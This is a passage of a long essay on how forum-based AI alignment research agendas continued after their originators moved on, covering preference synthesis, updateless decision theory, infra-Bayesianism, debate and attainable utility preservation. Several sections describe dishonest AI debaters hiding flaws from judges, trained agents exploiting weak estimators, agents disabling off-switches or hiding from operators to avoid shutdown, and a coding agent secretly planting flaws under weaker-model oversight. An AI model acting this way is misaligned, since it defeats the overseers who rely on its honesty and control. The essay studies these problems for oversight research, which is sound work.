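David Krueger, a machine learning academic, offered a less charitable explanation for gaps like these. His 2023 post *Publish or Perish* is a stylised account of conversations with AI safety researchers outside academia, whom he had urged to write up their work for machine learning venues. They told him that writing it up was a lot of work, that they already worked with the people they wanted to talk to, and that they did not know how to write such papers. He half seriously suggested that funders insist on legible output.

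He later remarked "cynically" that not publishing is a good way to create "a moat" around one's research. Newcomers have to talk to the author, who can act as a gatekeeper and need not worry that someone more skilled will make the work obsolete. He added that he was not accusing anyone of bad motives, but that incentives can influence people without their noticing.

One reader replied that anyone could follow a link to the Alignment Forum, whereas many journals charge for access. Daniel Kokotajlo, who works on AI forecasting, also rejected the idea of a moat. If anything, he thought, people who only posted on LessWrong were more exposed, because others could take their ideas and the posters would get less recognition. He believed researchers were sincere when they said that formatting work for academia was not worth the time. He allowed that they might be overestimating the effort because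 writing papers is boring and frustrating, but he found this far more plausible than a wish to keep out competitors. Krueger answered that people were acting in a way that created a moat, though he was not necessarily claiming that they meant to, and that more competition would push them to write more clearly.

Steven Byrnes, who studies alignment using neuroscience, defended the choice not to write papers. He thought that, for some people and projects, getting results into a machine learning conference would at least halve the research they did and shared with colleagues. He also disputed that posts fail to reach specialists. He wrote some of his own for neuroscientists, avoiding alignment jargon, and emailed researchers whose work he discussed. After two years in the field, he was confident that far more neuroscientists knew his ideas in detail than if he had spent the same time on peer-reviewed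 papers. He had no figures, but said neuroscientists sometimes told him he might be the first person outside their own circle and the referees to have read one of their papers closely.

David Manheim, who writes both for journals and for the forums, thought that researchers were wrong to consider only how publishing affects themselves. Publication is a public good, with most of the benefit going to other people, so authors who decide this way will publish too little. Byrnes replied that incentives also push the other way, because researchers win jobs and grants with visible signs of progress and may neglect progress itself. Manheim agreed, but he worried that researchers can easily mistake their work for progress when a reviewer would quickly find it half thought out, or a duplicate of something they had never heard of. He also thought Byrnes was unusually good among forum authors at seeking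 out specialists.

For someone trying to continue the work, the effect that Krueger describes matters more than the motive. Even if Kokotajlo is right about why people don't write papers, a successor will still struggle to pick up their work. Wentworth does not seem to have been trying to keep others out, since he met the people summarising his work and answered their criticisms in public. Yet three capable researchers had to talk to him to find out that he had lost faith in one of his main conjectures.

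Byrnes's approach probably works well while he is there to send the emails. A post he wrote for neuroscientists would still be useful afterwards, but the correspondence would stop. Manheim's argument fits succession best, because a successor may not appear until years later and cannot repay the author for a clear record. However, it supports clear records in general, not papers specifically. A one-page note that the 2022 proof had failed would also have been a public good, and would have taken much less work than a paper. Kokotajlo himself agreed that more people on LessWrong should make their work publishable. He wrote that the plan had been to do the research first and communicate it when the time was right, but that they were now out of time.

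### What posts keep

A paper usually presents the version of an idea that survived. Wentworth and Lorell's paper does not include any of Wentworth's earlier posts in its references, and it does not discuss resampling or the telephone theorem. Someone who read only the paper would get a clean theorem with complete proofs, but might well try resampling without knowing that Wentworth had already spent a lot of time on it.

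The posts preserve more of this history. Chan, Lang and Jenner could show that Wentworth was optimistic in April, September and December 2021 about running experiments soon, because he had said so in dated posts. In his 2022 update, he reported that he had hoped to have efficient methods for finding abstractions in simulated environments, and that this "basically didn't happen". He had also explained publicly that an earlier approach, based on linear approximations, had not worked out.

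The same update mentions two experiments. Wentworth and a colleague had tried to calculate abstractions in the Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off by simple rules, but this "basically did not work". He had also tried to find a local kind of abstraction in a network that generates images, and that had worked "quite well". He had written up neither experiment when the 2023 summary appeared. Even these brief mentions are more than most papers would include, but a successor would not know whether the idea behind the Game of Life attempt was wrong or the calculation was just too slow.

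Posts also keep objections next to the claims. Under the 2023 summary, one commenter asked how redundancy could account for the number three, since three objects on a bedroom floor have threeness in common but nobody could discover it by examining the rug alone. Another asked what counted as a "cognitive system" and how many of them were "most", since a defender could otherwise dismiss any counterexample. A commenter on a forum post also called *Natural Latents* thought it was circular to start from the fact that dogs are things and work backwards. The commenter contrasted this with thermodynamics, which began with the observation that heat moves stuff and only later arrived at its abstractions.

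A neuroscientist who had moved to publishing on LessWrong preferred it because experts discuss journal articles in private but discuss posts in the comments, where everyone can learn from them. But readers may find it hard to tell which objections the author accepted. Wentworth's replies to Chan, Lang and Jenner are valuable because he went through their criticisms one at a time. An objection without a reply could refute the post, or the author may never have seen it.

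### Whether the text survives

A successor also needs the posts to still be online. So far, the main archives have survived fairly well, because the people running the sites have repeatedly moved old material to new software, as they did with MIRI's old forum. Before that, when LessWrong itself moved to new software, users worried about losing the old posts. Its developers said they had tried hard not to break any incoming links and had used the old site's traffic data to check that they hadn't missed any.

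Arbital came closer to being lost. The project ended in 2017, but its website stayed up with less and less maintenance. By the 2025 announcement *Arbital has been imported to LessWrong*, users could no longer log in or create accounts, and pages loaded slowly or not at all. Eliezer Yudkowsky alone had written about a quarter of a million words there, mostly on subjects related to alignment. The LessWrong team worked with MIRI to move the public pages to LessWrong and planned to redirect the old addresses once Yudkowsky approved, though the announcement does not confirm that the redirects happened.

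Years earlier, the volunteers behind GreaterWrong, an alternative site for reading LessWrong, had copied Arbital, which includes work by Paul Christiano as well as Yudkowsky. Readers could use the copy when the original would not load.

Some features that helped people use the text were lost when it was moved. Arbital had guided reading paths and listed what a reader should know before starting a page. LessWrong imported these only in a limited, read-only form, so nobody can use them for new pages. The volunteers' copy also lacked many features, including the menu for switching between different explanations of the same topic. LessWrong kept that menu, and its team recommends that anyone who wants to make large changes to a page write a new version alongside the old one, which would let a successor update an explanation without overwriting the original.

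The remaining risk is that so much depends on the LessWrong team, which now looks after the old MIRI forum, the Alignment Forum, LessWrong and Arbital's public pages. Volunteer copies make losing the text less likely, but they can't include anything that was never public, and the team didn't move Arbital's non-public pages.

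## Forum agendas after their originators moved on

The histories of four agendas can help test the premise that nobody can fill the gaps in a forum record without the originator. The test is only partial, because none of the originators seems to have become unreachable. Most changed jobs or subjects, and one, Vanessa Kosoy, is still developing her agenda. But the histories usually show who took up the work, what they added, and whether the originator helped.

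### Armstrong's synthesis of preferences

Stuart Armstrong, the most prolific author in two clusters in the 2022 publication count, posted "Research Agenda v0.9" in 2019. It is a plan for turning one person's preferences into a utility function, which scores every possible history of the world.

The plan starts from partial preferences, each of which ranks one thing above another within the mental model the person was using at the time. Someone comparing two jobs might prefer the first while thinking only about pay, and have no opinion yet about the commute. People also have preferences about their preferences, like a smoker who wishes he did not want cigarettes. The forum post *Some Comments on Stuart Armstrong's "Research Agenda v0.9"* summarises the procedure. An AI sorts the partial preferences by level, combines them from the highest level down, and updates its procedure after finishing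 each level. It would therefore consider the smoker's wish before his craving, and the wish could reduce the craving's weight.

The Future of Life Institute's podcast page for *Synthesizing a human’s preferences into a utility function with Stuart Armstrong* (2019) describes Armstrong's proposal as a kind of inverse reinforcement learning, which means working out what someone wants from what they do. The AI does most of the inferring, but people have to supply the assumptions, the definitions and the method of synthesis. Armstrong spoke of "synthesising" preferences rather than learning them, partly because he did not think a person had a finished set of preferences for the AI to find.

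The record consists of a long main post and many short ones. At the top of *Combining individual preference utility functions*, Armstrong explained that he was writing so many small posts to have things to link to in the main documents. That post is about what to do after synthesising each person's preferences separately. Many people have preferences about how others live, including what religion they follow, and Armstrong thought this counted against simply adding up everyone's utility functions, weighted by the strength of their preferences.

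Armstrong was still at the University of Oxford when he gave a talk there on 30 January 2020 about aligning a powerful AI with human preferences. He later co-founded a company, Aligned AI. A search found no published work by anyone else that sets out to continue the 2019 agenda, but it could easily have missed someone who used part of the scheme under another name. The company could also have continued some of it privately.

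The record was at least clear enough that *Some Comments* could restate the procedure and argue with it. Its author was "extremely sympathetic" to the programme, and so a natural candidate to continue it. One obstacle may have been that nobody could say what would count as success. Readers asked Armstrong how an AI could aim for what an idealised version of the procedure would produce, and how anyone could be confident that the procedure captured what people care about. He answered the first question by saying that the AI could approximate the ideal procedure, much as one approximates full Bayesian updating in a very complex system. For the second, he pointed to the rest of the agenda, much of which is an argument that the procedure does capture this.

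A successor who changed the weights or the order of the levels would have had no agreed way to tell whether the result was better. It is also possible that the problem was workable and other researchers just preferred their own approaches.

### Updateless decision theory

Wei Dai's work on decision theory attracted people who developed it further. Eliezer Yudkowsky had not published his own approach, timeless decision theory, and Dai wrote in *Towards a New Decision Theory* that there was "little hope" he would do so any time soon. Dai therefore combined ideas from the forum's discussions with some of his own. Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of decision theory* dates the post to 13 August 2009 and notes that it does not yet use the name "updateless decision theory".

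The theory deals with situations in which an agent would want to commit in advance to a choice that it would refuse to make when the time came. The standard example is counterfactual mugging, which Vladimir Nesov had introduced on the forum that March. Suppose a reliable predictor tosses a fair coin. On tails, it asks you for $100. On heads, it pays you $10,000, but only if it predicts that you would have paid on tails. If the coin lands tails, paying just loses you $100, but before the toss you would have wanted to commit to paying.

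LessWrong's wiki page *Updateless Decision Theory* says that an agent refuses to pay under either of the two most common theories: causal decision theory, which considers what a choice would bring about, and evidential decision theory, which considers what it would be evidence for. The page treats this as a safety problem because an AI that disagrees with its own earlier plans has an incentive to modify itself, which is risky.

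Dai asked readers to imagine being an AI's decision algorithm. It has access to its own source code and to a string X that contains all its memories and sensory data, and it must choose an output Y. In a later post he fixed a bug in his first version. McAllister (2011), in *Wei Dai’s Updateless Decision Theory*, drew on both posts for a formal write-up. His algorithm ignores its input at first. For every possible rule f that assigns an output to each input, it calculates

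EU(f) = Σ M(f, E) × U(E),

where the sum runs over all the possible outcomes E. M(f, E) is how likely the algorithm judges E to be if it follows f, and U(E) is how good E would be. The algorithm finds the rule with the highest total, then looks up what that rule says to do with the input it has actually received.

In the coin example, the rule "pay on tails" has an expected value of ½ × $10,000 − ½ × $100 = $4,950, while "refuse" has an expected value of $0. The algorithm therefore pays, even after observing tails.

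Choosing a whole rule also helps identical copies coordinate. Suppose two copies of a program, numbered 1 and 2, must each pick A or B and win only if they pick differently. A rule can assign A to copy 1 and B to copy 2, while an algorithm that handles one input at a time has no particular basis for assigning A rather than B to copy 1.

The theory is also unfinished because it does not specify where the formula's M comes from. What an algorithm will output is a mathematical fact, so an algorithm that does not yet know its own output is uncertain about mathematics. MIRI's research agenda, *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests* by Nate Soares and Benya Fallenstein, took on both subjects, with a section on decision theory followed by one on logical uncertainty. A LessWrong commenter had made the related complaint that the theory achieved consistency almost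 by definition but gave little idea of how to choose the strategy.

Other forum authors wrote their own explanations of UDT. *Another attempt to explain UDT* describes Dai's central idea as acting as if you were all of your copies at once. For example, if you wake up and don't know whether it is Monday or Tuesday, you treat it as both until you find out.

Armstrong was among those who developed the theory. His technical report *Anthropic Decision Theory* covers agents who do not know which of several similar observers they are. He describes anthropic decision theory as the "Anthropic version" of updateless decision theory and of a close relative, functional decision theory. He applied his theory to the doomsday argument and one other well-known puzzle.

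Yudkowsky and Soares brought these ideas to academic philosophers in a paper on functional decision theory. A critic replied in *On Functional Decision Theory* with a case in which an agent can take one or both of two transparent boxes that a predictor has already filled. Taking both always gives the agent $1,000 more than taking one. However, nearly everyone who takes one box leaves with a million dollars, while most people who take both leave with $1,000. Yudkowsky and Soares judge a pattern of behaviour by how well it turns out for the agent, so they favour taking one box. The critic thinks that taking both is rational and that those who take one are irrational people whom the predictor happens to reward.

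People can agree on the problem's payoffs and on what each theory recommends, but not on which recommendation is right. Others still worked on the problem, and the disagreement may even have encouraged them, because each new puzzle gave supporters and critics something definite to argue about.

The history is a weak test of what happens without the originator, because Dai did not leave. He was still posting on LessWrong in 2025, although his posts about illegible safety problems were on a different subject. It is unclear whether McAllister, who cites Dai's posts, also asked him questions. Even so, the posts alone were probably enough to write down the algorithm, since they described it precisely enough for Dai to find a bug in it.

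### Infra-Bayesianism

Dai's theory, UDT, reappeared about a decade later in work by Kosoy and Alexander Appel, who posts as Diffractor. They wrote in *Introduction To The Infra-Bayesianism Sequence* that their new approach to learning and decision-making "naturally leads to an implementation of UDT".

A standard Bayesian agent has a list of hypotheses, each of which gives a probability to everything the agent might observe. Its usual guarantees assume that the true hypothesis is on the list. This is unrealistic for an agent in a world far more complicated than itself, particularly if the world includes the agent. Infra-Bayesianism allows a hypothesis to predict only some of what the agent might observe. For example, a hypothesis might give an 80% chance of rain on every even-numbered day and no probability for odd-numbered days. The agent treats the set of all probability distributions that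 fit this description as one hypothesis, and judges each plan by how well it would do under the worst of them. A plan that relies only on the even days keeps its value whatever the weather is on odd days.

The theory's mathematical objects are called infradistributions. According to *infra-Bayesianism*, an entry in the online mathematics reference nLab, they generalise the sets of distributions used in the older field of imprecise probability, just as those sets generalise single distributions.

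Appel was effectively the first newcomer, and he had the originator's help from early on. He became interested in what he called Kosoy's "scattered posts" on incomplete models, and the two then worked together for five months to produce the sequence. It was still hard for others to learn. One reader, who thought both authors were very good at giving intuitions, found it really dense and difficult to understand fully because of its advanced mathematics and textbook style.

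Kosoy discussed the sequence in an AXRP interview in March 2021. LessWrong users then organised *Infra-Bayesianism with Vanessa Kosoy*, an online session with half an hour for listening to the interview or reading the transcript and an hour and a half for discussion. In September 2022, Diffractor, Parker and Garrod (2022) published *Infra-Exercises, Part 1*, a set of problems for people who wanted to learn the theory well enough to develop their own proofs. They acknowledged remarks that the existing posts were "quite a formidable body of work to chew through".

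In a note later added to the introduction to their sequence, Kosoy and Appel no longer recommend it to beginners, because it uses obsolete notation and was not written for teaching. They recommend Brittany Gelb's *Fundamentals of Infra-Bayesianism* instead. Gelb explains the motivation, then reviews ordinary reinforcement learning theory, in which an agent learns from rewards, before generalising it. A reader who started with Kosoy and Appel's sequence would have needed to know much of that already.

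According to the note, the old sequence also contains some results not covered anywhere else. Kosoy has put part of the theory on arXiv, including a 2024 paper on bandit problems, in which a learner repeatedly chooses between options without knowing how much reward each one gives. But someone who read only the papers and Gelb's introduction would miss the results found only in the old sequence, and would have to learn the old notation to understand them.

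Kosoy kept extending the agenda while others were learning it. By the time of AXRP's *Infra-Bayesian Physicalism with Vanessa Kosoy* (2022), she had added a theory of how an agent should form beliefs when it is part of the physical world. She worked on alignment full-time as a research associate at MIRI and had also received support from the Long-Term Future Fund, which makes grants for reducing large-scale risks.

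This agenda cannot show what would happen without its originator, but it does suggest how much help a newcomer would need. The theory had exact definitions and proofs from the start, and Kosoy was available for interviews and joint work, but learners still needed exercises and a second introduction. Had Kosoy stopped in 2021, a successor might have needed months just to learn to use the proofs.

### Obfuscated arguments in AI debate

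The obfuscated arguments problem, which Beth Barnes and Paul Christiano described in 2020, has the longest chain of successors of the four. It concerns AI debate, a method Christiano proposed in 2018 with Geoffrey Irving and Dario Amodei. In a debate, two AI systems argue about the answer to a question too hard for a person to judge directly. They break the disputed claim into smaller claims, then break down one of those, and so on until they reach a claim simple enough for a human to judge. The hope was that an honest debater could always steer towards the flaw in a dishonest argument, so the judge would need to check only one small piece.

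Barnes and Christiano, in *Debate update*, tested debate with human debaters and judges on physics questions. They found that a dishonest debater could often construct an argument with a fatal error that was very hard to locate. Their simplified example uses a huge number that is the product of two large primes. The dishonest debater claims that the number has no factors, and splits this into two claims, that it has none below some number X and none above it. A quick test shows that the number is not prime, so the honest debater knows that one of the two claims is false. But finding out which one would require factoring the number, which nobody knows how to do efficiently.

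This argument looks suspicious, and Barnes and Christiano did not expect that particular trick to cause trouble. They also gave a general recipe for defending a false claim F. The dishonest debater chooses a statement A that is about 50% likely to be true, and asserts both "A" and "A implies F". Exactly one of these is false, but nobody knows which. Each can be split in two in a similar way, which gives four claims, still with only one false. After ten rounds there are 1,024 claims, and the honest debater can say only that each has about a 0.1% chance of being false.

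Honest arguments can also be long and depend on every step. In one about a physics problem, the debaters already had around 30 claims after expanding less than half of the tree. The judge often needed to be at least 99% confident to side with the honest debater on the smallest claims. If judges rejected every long argument that depended on all its steps, they would reject many true ones.

The post included several things that would help someone continue the work. It gave the conditions that make an argument obfuscated and included argument trees for specific physics questions. It also described seven earlier problems with the rules of debate, how the team had tried to fix each one, and how they had screened out inattentive judges. But one reader found that a linked Google document was private. Barnes also said in the comments that she planned to post soon about how obfuscated arguments affected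 iterated amplification, a related approach, and another reader later asked where that post was and whether it was still in her drafts.

It also contained a hint about what to try next. Barnes and Christiano thought people could still trust an argument "robust enough that it is correct unless it has many flaws", because if it were wrong, even a random search would probably find a flaw. They doubted that enough important decisions had arguments like this.

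Barnes was a researcher at OpenAI when AXRP interviewed her in April 2021. She later founded METR, which measures what AI models can do. Irving, one of the people who took up the problem, already had a connection to Barnes. She and Christiano had thanked him for feedback on their post, and credited him and others with raising the general problem several years before. Jonah Brown-Cohen of Google DeepMind, who also took it up, was newer to the problem and is not among the people they thanked.

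Irving, Brown-Cohen and Georgios Piliouras had first avoided the problem with a method that doesn't split claims up. One debater writes out the whole argument in steps a person could judge, and the other points to a step that is wrong. This works, but the argument may be far too long to write. If an AI needs 1,000 steps and each takes another 1,000 steps to explain to a person, the full argument has a million steps, whereas debaters who expanded only the disputed step would write about 2,000.

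*Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* (Brown-Cohen, 2024) described mathematically how this shortcut fails. If the AI "just knows" the answers to some questions but cannot always tell when an answer is wrong, the dishonest debater can hide one false answer among the rest. Brown-Cohen suggested letting the second debater challenge the first to solve similar problems for which the second already had hidden solutions. Failing to solve them would expose the first debater. He promised examples where this would work and others where it would not, so readers could also learn what to avoid.

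#### The prover-estimator theorem

A year later, *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) proposed a different solution. The prover, Alice, breaks a claim into smaller claims. The estimator, Bob, gives each one a probability of being true and no longer has to find the false one. Alice picks a claim for the next round and says whether Bob's estimate is too high, too low or about right. She gains if later estimates, or the human judge in the last round, show she was right about the direction of the error, and loses if she was wrong.

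Suppose Alice offers 100 claims, one of which is false, and neither player knows which one. Bob gives each claim a 1% chance of being false. Alice can do little better than guess where he is wrong, and his error on most claims is tiny, so she gains almost nothing from the deception.

However, Bob can also defeat some true arguments by doubting every claim slightly. An honest Alice therefore needs a stable argument to win. Suppose each of her smaller claims has at most a probability ε of being wrong. Her argument is ρ-stable if the conclusion then has at most a probability ρ × ε of being wrong, however the errors are correlated. The lower ρ is, the less a few errors affect the conclusion.

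For example, Alice might argue that most published studies support a drug because two-thirds of them do. To overturn that majority, someone would have to discredit a sixth of all the studies, which is a quarter of the favourable ones. If each favourable study had a 25% chance of being wrong, the majority would certainly be overturned in the worst case, so ρ is 4. For a proof of 1,000 steps that fails if any step is wrong, ρ is 1,000.

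The theorem has two halves with different assumptions. The first guarantees an honest Alice an expected reward of at least 1/ρ^(d+1), where d sets the number of rounds. It assumes that her argument is stable and that she can correctly answer every question that arises from it, both with high probability. With ρ = 4 and d = 3, the reward is at least 1/256, which is small but detectable over repeated debates.

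The second half limits what a dishonest Alice can expect to gain, and does not assume stability. Bob can keep her average reward over many questions close to the most she could earn for a correct answer, multiplied by the fraction of questions she answers correctly. To do this, he needs access to the same abilities as Alice, plus extra computation that grows as 2^(3q), where q is the number of smaller claims in each round. This factor is 64 when q = 2 and about a billion when q = 10, so the method needs a small fixed number of claims per round. The result also assumes that Bob adapts to Alice's strategy after she has settled on it.

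Barnes, the originator, helped her successors. Brown-Cohen and colleagues thank her for "good probing" of the stability requirement. She also commented on *Prover-Estimator Debate*, a forum summary that Brown-Cohen and Irving posted in June 2025. She was impressed by the technical work, but did not think the protocol solved the examples in her original post. Those examples included honest arguments that were long and unstable. She had wanted a way to tell such arguments from dishonest ones, but the new protocol rejects both. She also found the paper's title a bit misleading.

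Irving agreed that the result should not greatly change anyone's view of whether obfuscated arguments were a problem. Brown-Cohen and Irving had already written that they had not resolved whether most questions have stable arguments in practice. Jacob Pfau asked why the result was not a bigger step. He thought most people who knew about the problem had not realised that it only threatened the guarantee for honest arguments. Barnes replied that she had always seen it that way. Her 2020 post describes the difficulty as telling honest arguments from dishonest ones, so she could reasonably think a careful reader would have known. Still, people who had followed the problem for years disagreed about what it was.

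A reader also asked in the comments what would happen if Alice knew where the flaw was and Bob did not. Irving explained that the two were supposed to have access to the same heuristics, for example because they were copies of one model. He was surprised to find that the word "heuristic" was not in the final text, and attributed the omission to having worked with the assumption for years. The paper modelled the assumption mathematically, but this reader had not recognised it.

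#### The newer researchers

The first version of the paper also had an error in its main theorem, which Lijie Chen, Jiawei Li and Zhiyang Xun found and fixed. The original definition of stability used the probability of each claim given the ones before it, whereas the corrected version uses each claim's overall probability. All three became coauthors on the revised paper, dated July 2026. The forum summary predates the correction, so someone who relied on it would learn the older version.

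In October 2026, the same three and Brown-Cohen published a replacement for the protocol in *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026). Bob no longer estimates probabilities. He either shows that Alice's argument is too sensitive to small errors, in which case she loses, or picks one of her claims to debate further. If Alice says that 50 of 99 studies support a conclusion, one bad study would overturn it, so Bob can object. If she says that two-thirds do and the conclusion is false, she must have misdescribed at least a quarter of the studies she cites, so Bob has at least a one in four chance of catching her by checking one at random.

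Over three rounds, that chance is at least one in 64. Checking everything would mean checking 99³ claims, or nearly a million. Unlike the earlier theorem, the new guarantee holds for each question and not just on average, and an honest player does not have to adapt to the opponent's strategy. Li and colleagues also proved that, for this class of problems, no protocol can do substantially better if it treats human judgement as a black box that only answers questions. The next successor therefore has the fairly definite task of finding some structure in human judgement and using it.

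In the talk *Adversarial Scalable Oversight for Truthfulness*, Sam Bowman described another programme of debates between AIs, moderated by people, as a "fork" of the work by Irving, Christiano, Barnes and others. *Debate is efficient with your time* (2026), a theory paper, cites an earlier forum write-up by Barnes and Christiano alongside preprints and conference papers, so publication on a forum has not stopped academics from using their work.

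People with no apparent connection to the group have also started to test the 2025 results. In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) trained agents to play prover-estimator games. The agents exploited a weak estimator or settled into play that conveyed no useful information, instead of becoming honest. This is a serious problem for anyone who wants to use the protocol, though it does not contradict the theorem, which describes the best strategies but does not show that training will find them.

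*Correlated evidence can quietly break debate's stability construction*, a forum post, takes up a question that the 2025 paper had listed as open. The paper showed how to make an argument stable by taking a majority vote over independent pieces of evidence, but the judge cannot verify that they are independent. If 50 studies all used the same faulty data, they could all be wrong together. The post's analysis may be wrong, and its author posted it partly because no expert had checked it. The author did not work on debate and chose the question from the published record.

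### What the continued agendas share

People continued some of these agendas, possibly because the problem was defined precisely enough to work on, some of the same people stayed involved, or an institution paid for the work.

| Agenda | Exactness of the problem | People who linked old and new work | Institutions behind later work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preference synthesis | No agreed test of success | None found | None found |
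| Updateless decision theory | Agreed payoffs and a formula, but a dispute over the right choice | Yudkowsky and Armstrong, among others | MIRI, Oxford |
| Infra-Bayesianism | Definitions and proofs | Kosoy and Appel | MIRI |
| Obfuscated arguments | Informal in 2020, mathematical by 2024 | Irving | Google DeepMind, UK AI Security Institute, universities |

The three continued agendas had all of these advantages to some degree, so four cases are too few to show which ones mattered. They do rule out the simplest institutional explanation, that an agenda will continue if its originator has a university post. Armstrong was at Oxford when he published his agenda and for at least some months afterwards, yet nobody there seems to have taken it over. Institutions probably mattered more in the debate case because they employed the successors.

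People who already knew the problem seem to have been most useful early on. The 2020 debate post had no theorem for a mathematician to improve. Irving knew the problem, and he and Brown-Cohen spent years turning it into definitions. Appel did something similar with Kosoy's scattered posts, and Kosoy helped. McAllister may have been an exception who needed only Dai's posts.

Exactness seems to have mattered most for later researchers. Chen, Li and Xun could find an error in the theorem because it made a claim that was either true or false. The post on correlated evidence could start from an assumption identified in the paper as a weakness. Someone who wanted to improve Armstrong's procedure had nothing comparable to check it against. Formal statements also appeared on the forum, including Dai's algorithm and Kosoy and Appel's proofs, but in the debate case outsiders joined only after the paper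 was published.

People other than Barnes and Christiano formalised their problem, proved a theorem about it, corrected the theorem and then replaced the protocol, so the premise that nobody can fill the gaps without the originator is too strong. A weaker version still holds. Strangers rarely take over directly from posts, and usually arrive after someone closer to the originator has made the problem exact. None of these histories shows what would have happened without such a person. If Barnes had been unreachable in 2025, the mathematics would have been the same, but readers might have taken much longer to notice that it left out her original examples.

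## Agendas with papers and code that also lost momentum

The fourth premise of the case against forum records is that papers with code and formal problem statements would have supplied what posts leave out. Three well-known alignment agendas provide a rough check on whether a formal record is enough to keep an agenda going, since each had produced at least one paper by the time its main authors turned to other work.

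### Attainable utility preservation

A factory robot that earns reward for assembling widgets may break expensive equipment on the way, because its designers forgot to include the equipment in the reward. Correcting the reward afterwards doesn't repair the equipment. *Conservative Agency via Attainable Utility Preservation* (Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli, 2019) proposed a penalty to make such damage less likely. Under attainable utility preservation (AUP), an agent loses reward whenever an action changes how well it could pursue other goals, even goals picked at random. Breaking equipment makes many goals harder to reach, probably including the one the designers failed to write down.

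Let Qᵢ(s, a) be the most reward the agent could expect for auxiliary goal i if it took action a in situation s and from then on pursued only that goal. The penalty compares each action with doing nothing, written ∅:

Penalty(s, a) = Σᵢ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅)|

The agent then maximises

R(s, a) − λ × Penalty(s, a) / Scale(s),

where R is the designers' reward and Scale(s) is the sum of all the Qᵢ(s, ∅). The designers choose λ, and a higher value makes the agent more cautious.

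Suppose a robot has three auxiliary goals, with values of 10, 6 and 4 if it does nothing. The penalty for an action is λ times the total change in these values, divided by their sum, 20. Turner and his co-authors set λ to 0.67 by default. Pushing a crate into a corner would change the values to 5, 6 and 1, a total change of 8, so the penalty is 0.67 × 8/20, or about 0.27. A step around the crate changes them only to 10, 5 and 4, for a penalty of about 0.03. Reaching the target gives a reward of 1 but ends the episode, which drops all three values to zero, so the robot keeps 1 − λ, or 0.33. Its total is about 0.06 if it pushes the crate and 0.23 if it takes three steps around it. If λ were above 1, finishing would lower the robot's total, so it would never finish, as happened in the experiments.

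The penalty counts increases as well as decreases in what the agent could achieve, because a penalty on decreases alone would not discourage the agent from hiding from its operators to avoid shutdown. An agent that is about to be switched off can achieve almost nothing, so hiding would greatly increase what it could achieve.

Turner and colleagues tested AUP in five gridworlds, small maps on which an agent moves one square at a time. Four tested whether the agent would push a crate irretrievably into a corner, bump into a person, disable its off-switch, or block a pallet moving towards someone. In the fifth, the agent earned its reward by saving a vase from the end of a conveyor belt, and failed if it then put the vase back. An AUP agent that could plan ahead with an accurate model of the world passed all five tests, while an ordinary agent failed three. Relative reachability, an earlier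 method that penalises an agent for making states harder to reach, failed the off-switch and vase tests, though the team expected it to pass them with their design choices.

The paper explains why AUP without a planning model failed the off-switch test, so a successor would not have to rediscover the failure. An agent that does nothing now could still disable the switch on its next move, so disabling it immediately seems to change very little. For an auxiliary goal of staying switched on, the penalty would be 1, whereas comparing with an actual shutdown would make it 250. The remedy was to simulate several steps ahead.

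*Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* (Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli, 2020) tested AUP in SafeLife, a game based on the Game of Life with billions of possible states. The agent earned reward for creating or removing certain cells, and the team measured side effects by how much it disturbed green patterns that did not affect its reward. This time AUP used only one auxiliary goal, which came from a small network trained to compress random observations into a single number. Compared with the same training algorithm without the penalty, AUP cut side effects by 72% on the easiest task and by 61% on the most chaotic one, where it also earned 11% more reward. On the other two tasks, it cut them by only a quarter in one case and by 37% in the other, where it earned less reward. A crude penalty on any change to the starting state prevented more side effects on both of those tasks, but an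 agent trained with it usually earned no reward on the most chaotic one.

The SafeLife paper also left an unexplained result for others to investigate. Adding auxiliary goals had reduced side effects in the gridworlds, but the results with four and eight goals in SafeLife surprised the team, who thought that a better understanding of what the network had learned might explain them. Both papers link to public code. This record is excellent by the standards of the previous sections, because it includes an exact method, a documented failure and an obvious next question.

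In 2022, Turner stopped working on methods of this kind, which are called impact measures. He collected the work in his doctoral thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), and moved on to other subjects, including ways of steering language models. He later joined Google DeepMind.

Other people have kept using parts of AUP. *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism through Considerate Self-imagination* (2025) adopts its comparison with doing nothing at each step, but penalises only harmful changes. That may suit the paper's agents, but a version of AUP that counted only decreases failed the off-switch test in 2019. *An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal* (2026) mentions AUP mainly to contrast it, as a method that protects the agent's own options, with a new method that protects somebody else's.

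The most substantial follow-up is by Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*. They identified three limits of the original method: it needs the best achievable score for every auxiliary goal, it gives no principled way to choose λ, and it guarantees nothing about how often harm occurs. They kept the form of the penalty but replaced the auxiliary goals with scores from any set of overseers, such as smaller language models. They also replaced the fixed λ with one that adjusts after every action:

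new λ = old λ + η × (loss − α)

Here α is the rate of harm the operator will tolerate and η sets the size of the adjustment. With α at 5% and η at 0.3, one harmful action raises λ by 0.285 and one harmless action lowers it by 0.015. Nineteen harmless actions therefore cancel one harmful action, which is how the rule holds the long-run rate of harm near one in 20.

They tried this on a coding agent that sometimes had secret instructions to plant a flaw in its work, with weaker models overseeing it. With a 5% target, flawed code got through on 5.0% of 300 tasks, compared with 55% without oversight. But the agent solved only 14% of the tasks, compared with 29% without oversight and 12% when the system always chose the most cautious option.

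This work builds on Turner's formula more than it addresses his problem. He wanted to prevent irreversible damage, but Overman and Bayati acknowledge that a method for controlling an average rate is less suitable for extremely rare catastrophes. The method also depends on somebody noticing the harm afterwards.

Someone who knew only the two AUP papers would also miss part of Turner's reason for the work. He introduced the idea in a forum post and later wrote a sequence about impact. In his posts he explained that he valued the research mostly as a way to become less confused about what impact is, and he doubted that a penalty would protect anyone once a careless developer set it too low or removed it. A successor who relied only on the papers might spend years improving the penalty, which was not Turner's main goal.

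### Logical induction

The theory of logical induction is even more exact than AUP. It concerns logical uncertainty, which was on MIRI's agenda when its first forum opened. Ordinary probability theory cannot describe someone who is unsure of a mathematical fact, because it requires that if one claim implies another, the second is at least as probable as the first. Suppose the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7. Then "1 + 1 = 2" implies that it is, so a perfect reasoner has to be as sure of the digit as of the sum, even without having calculated it.

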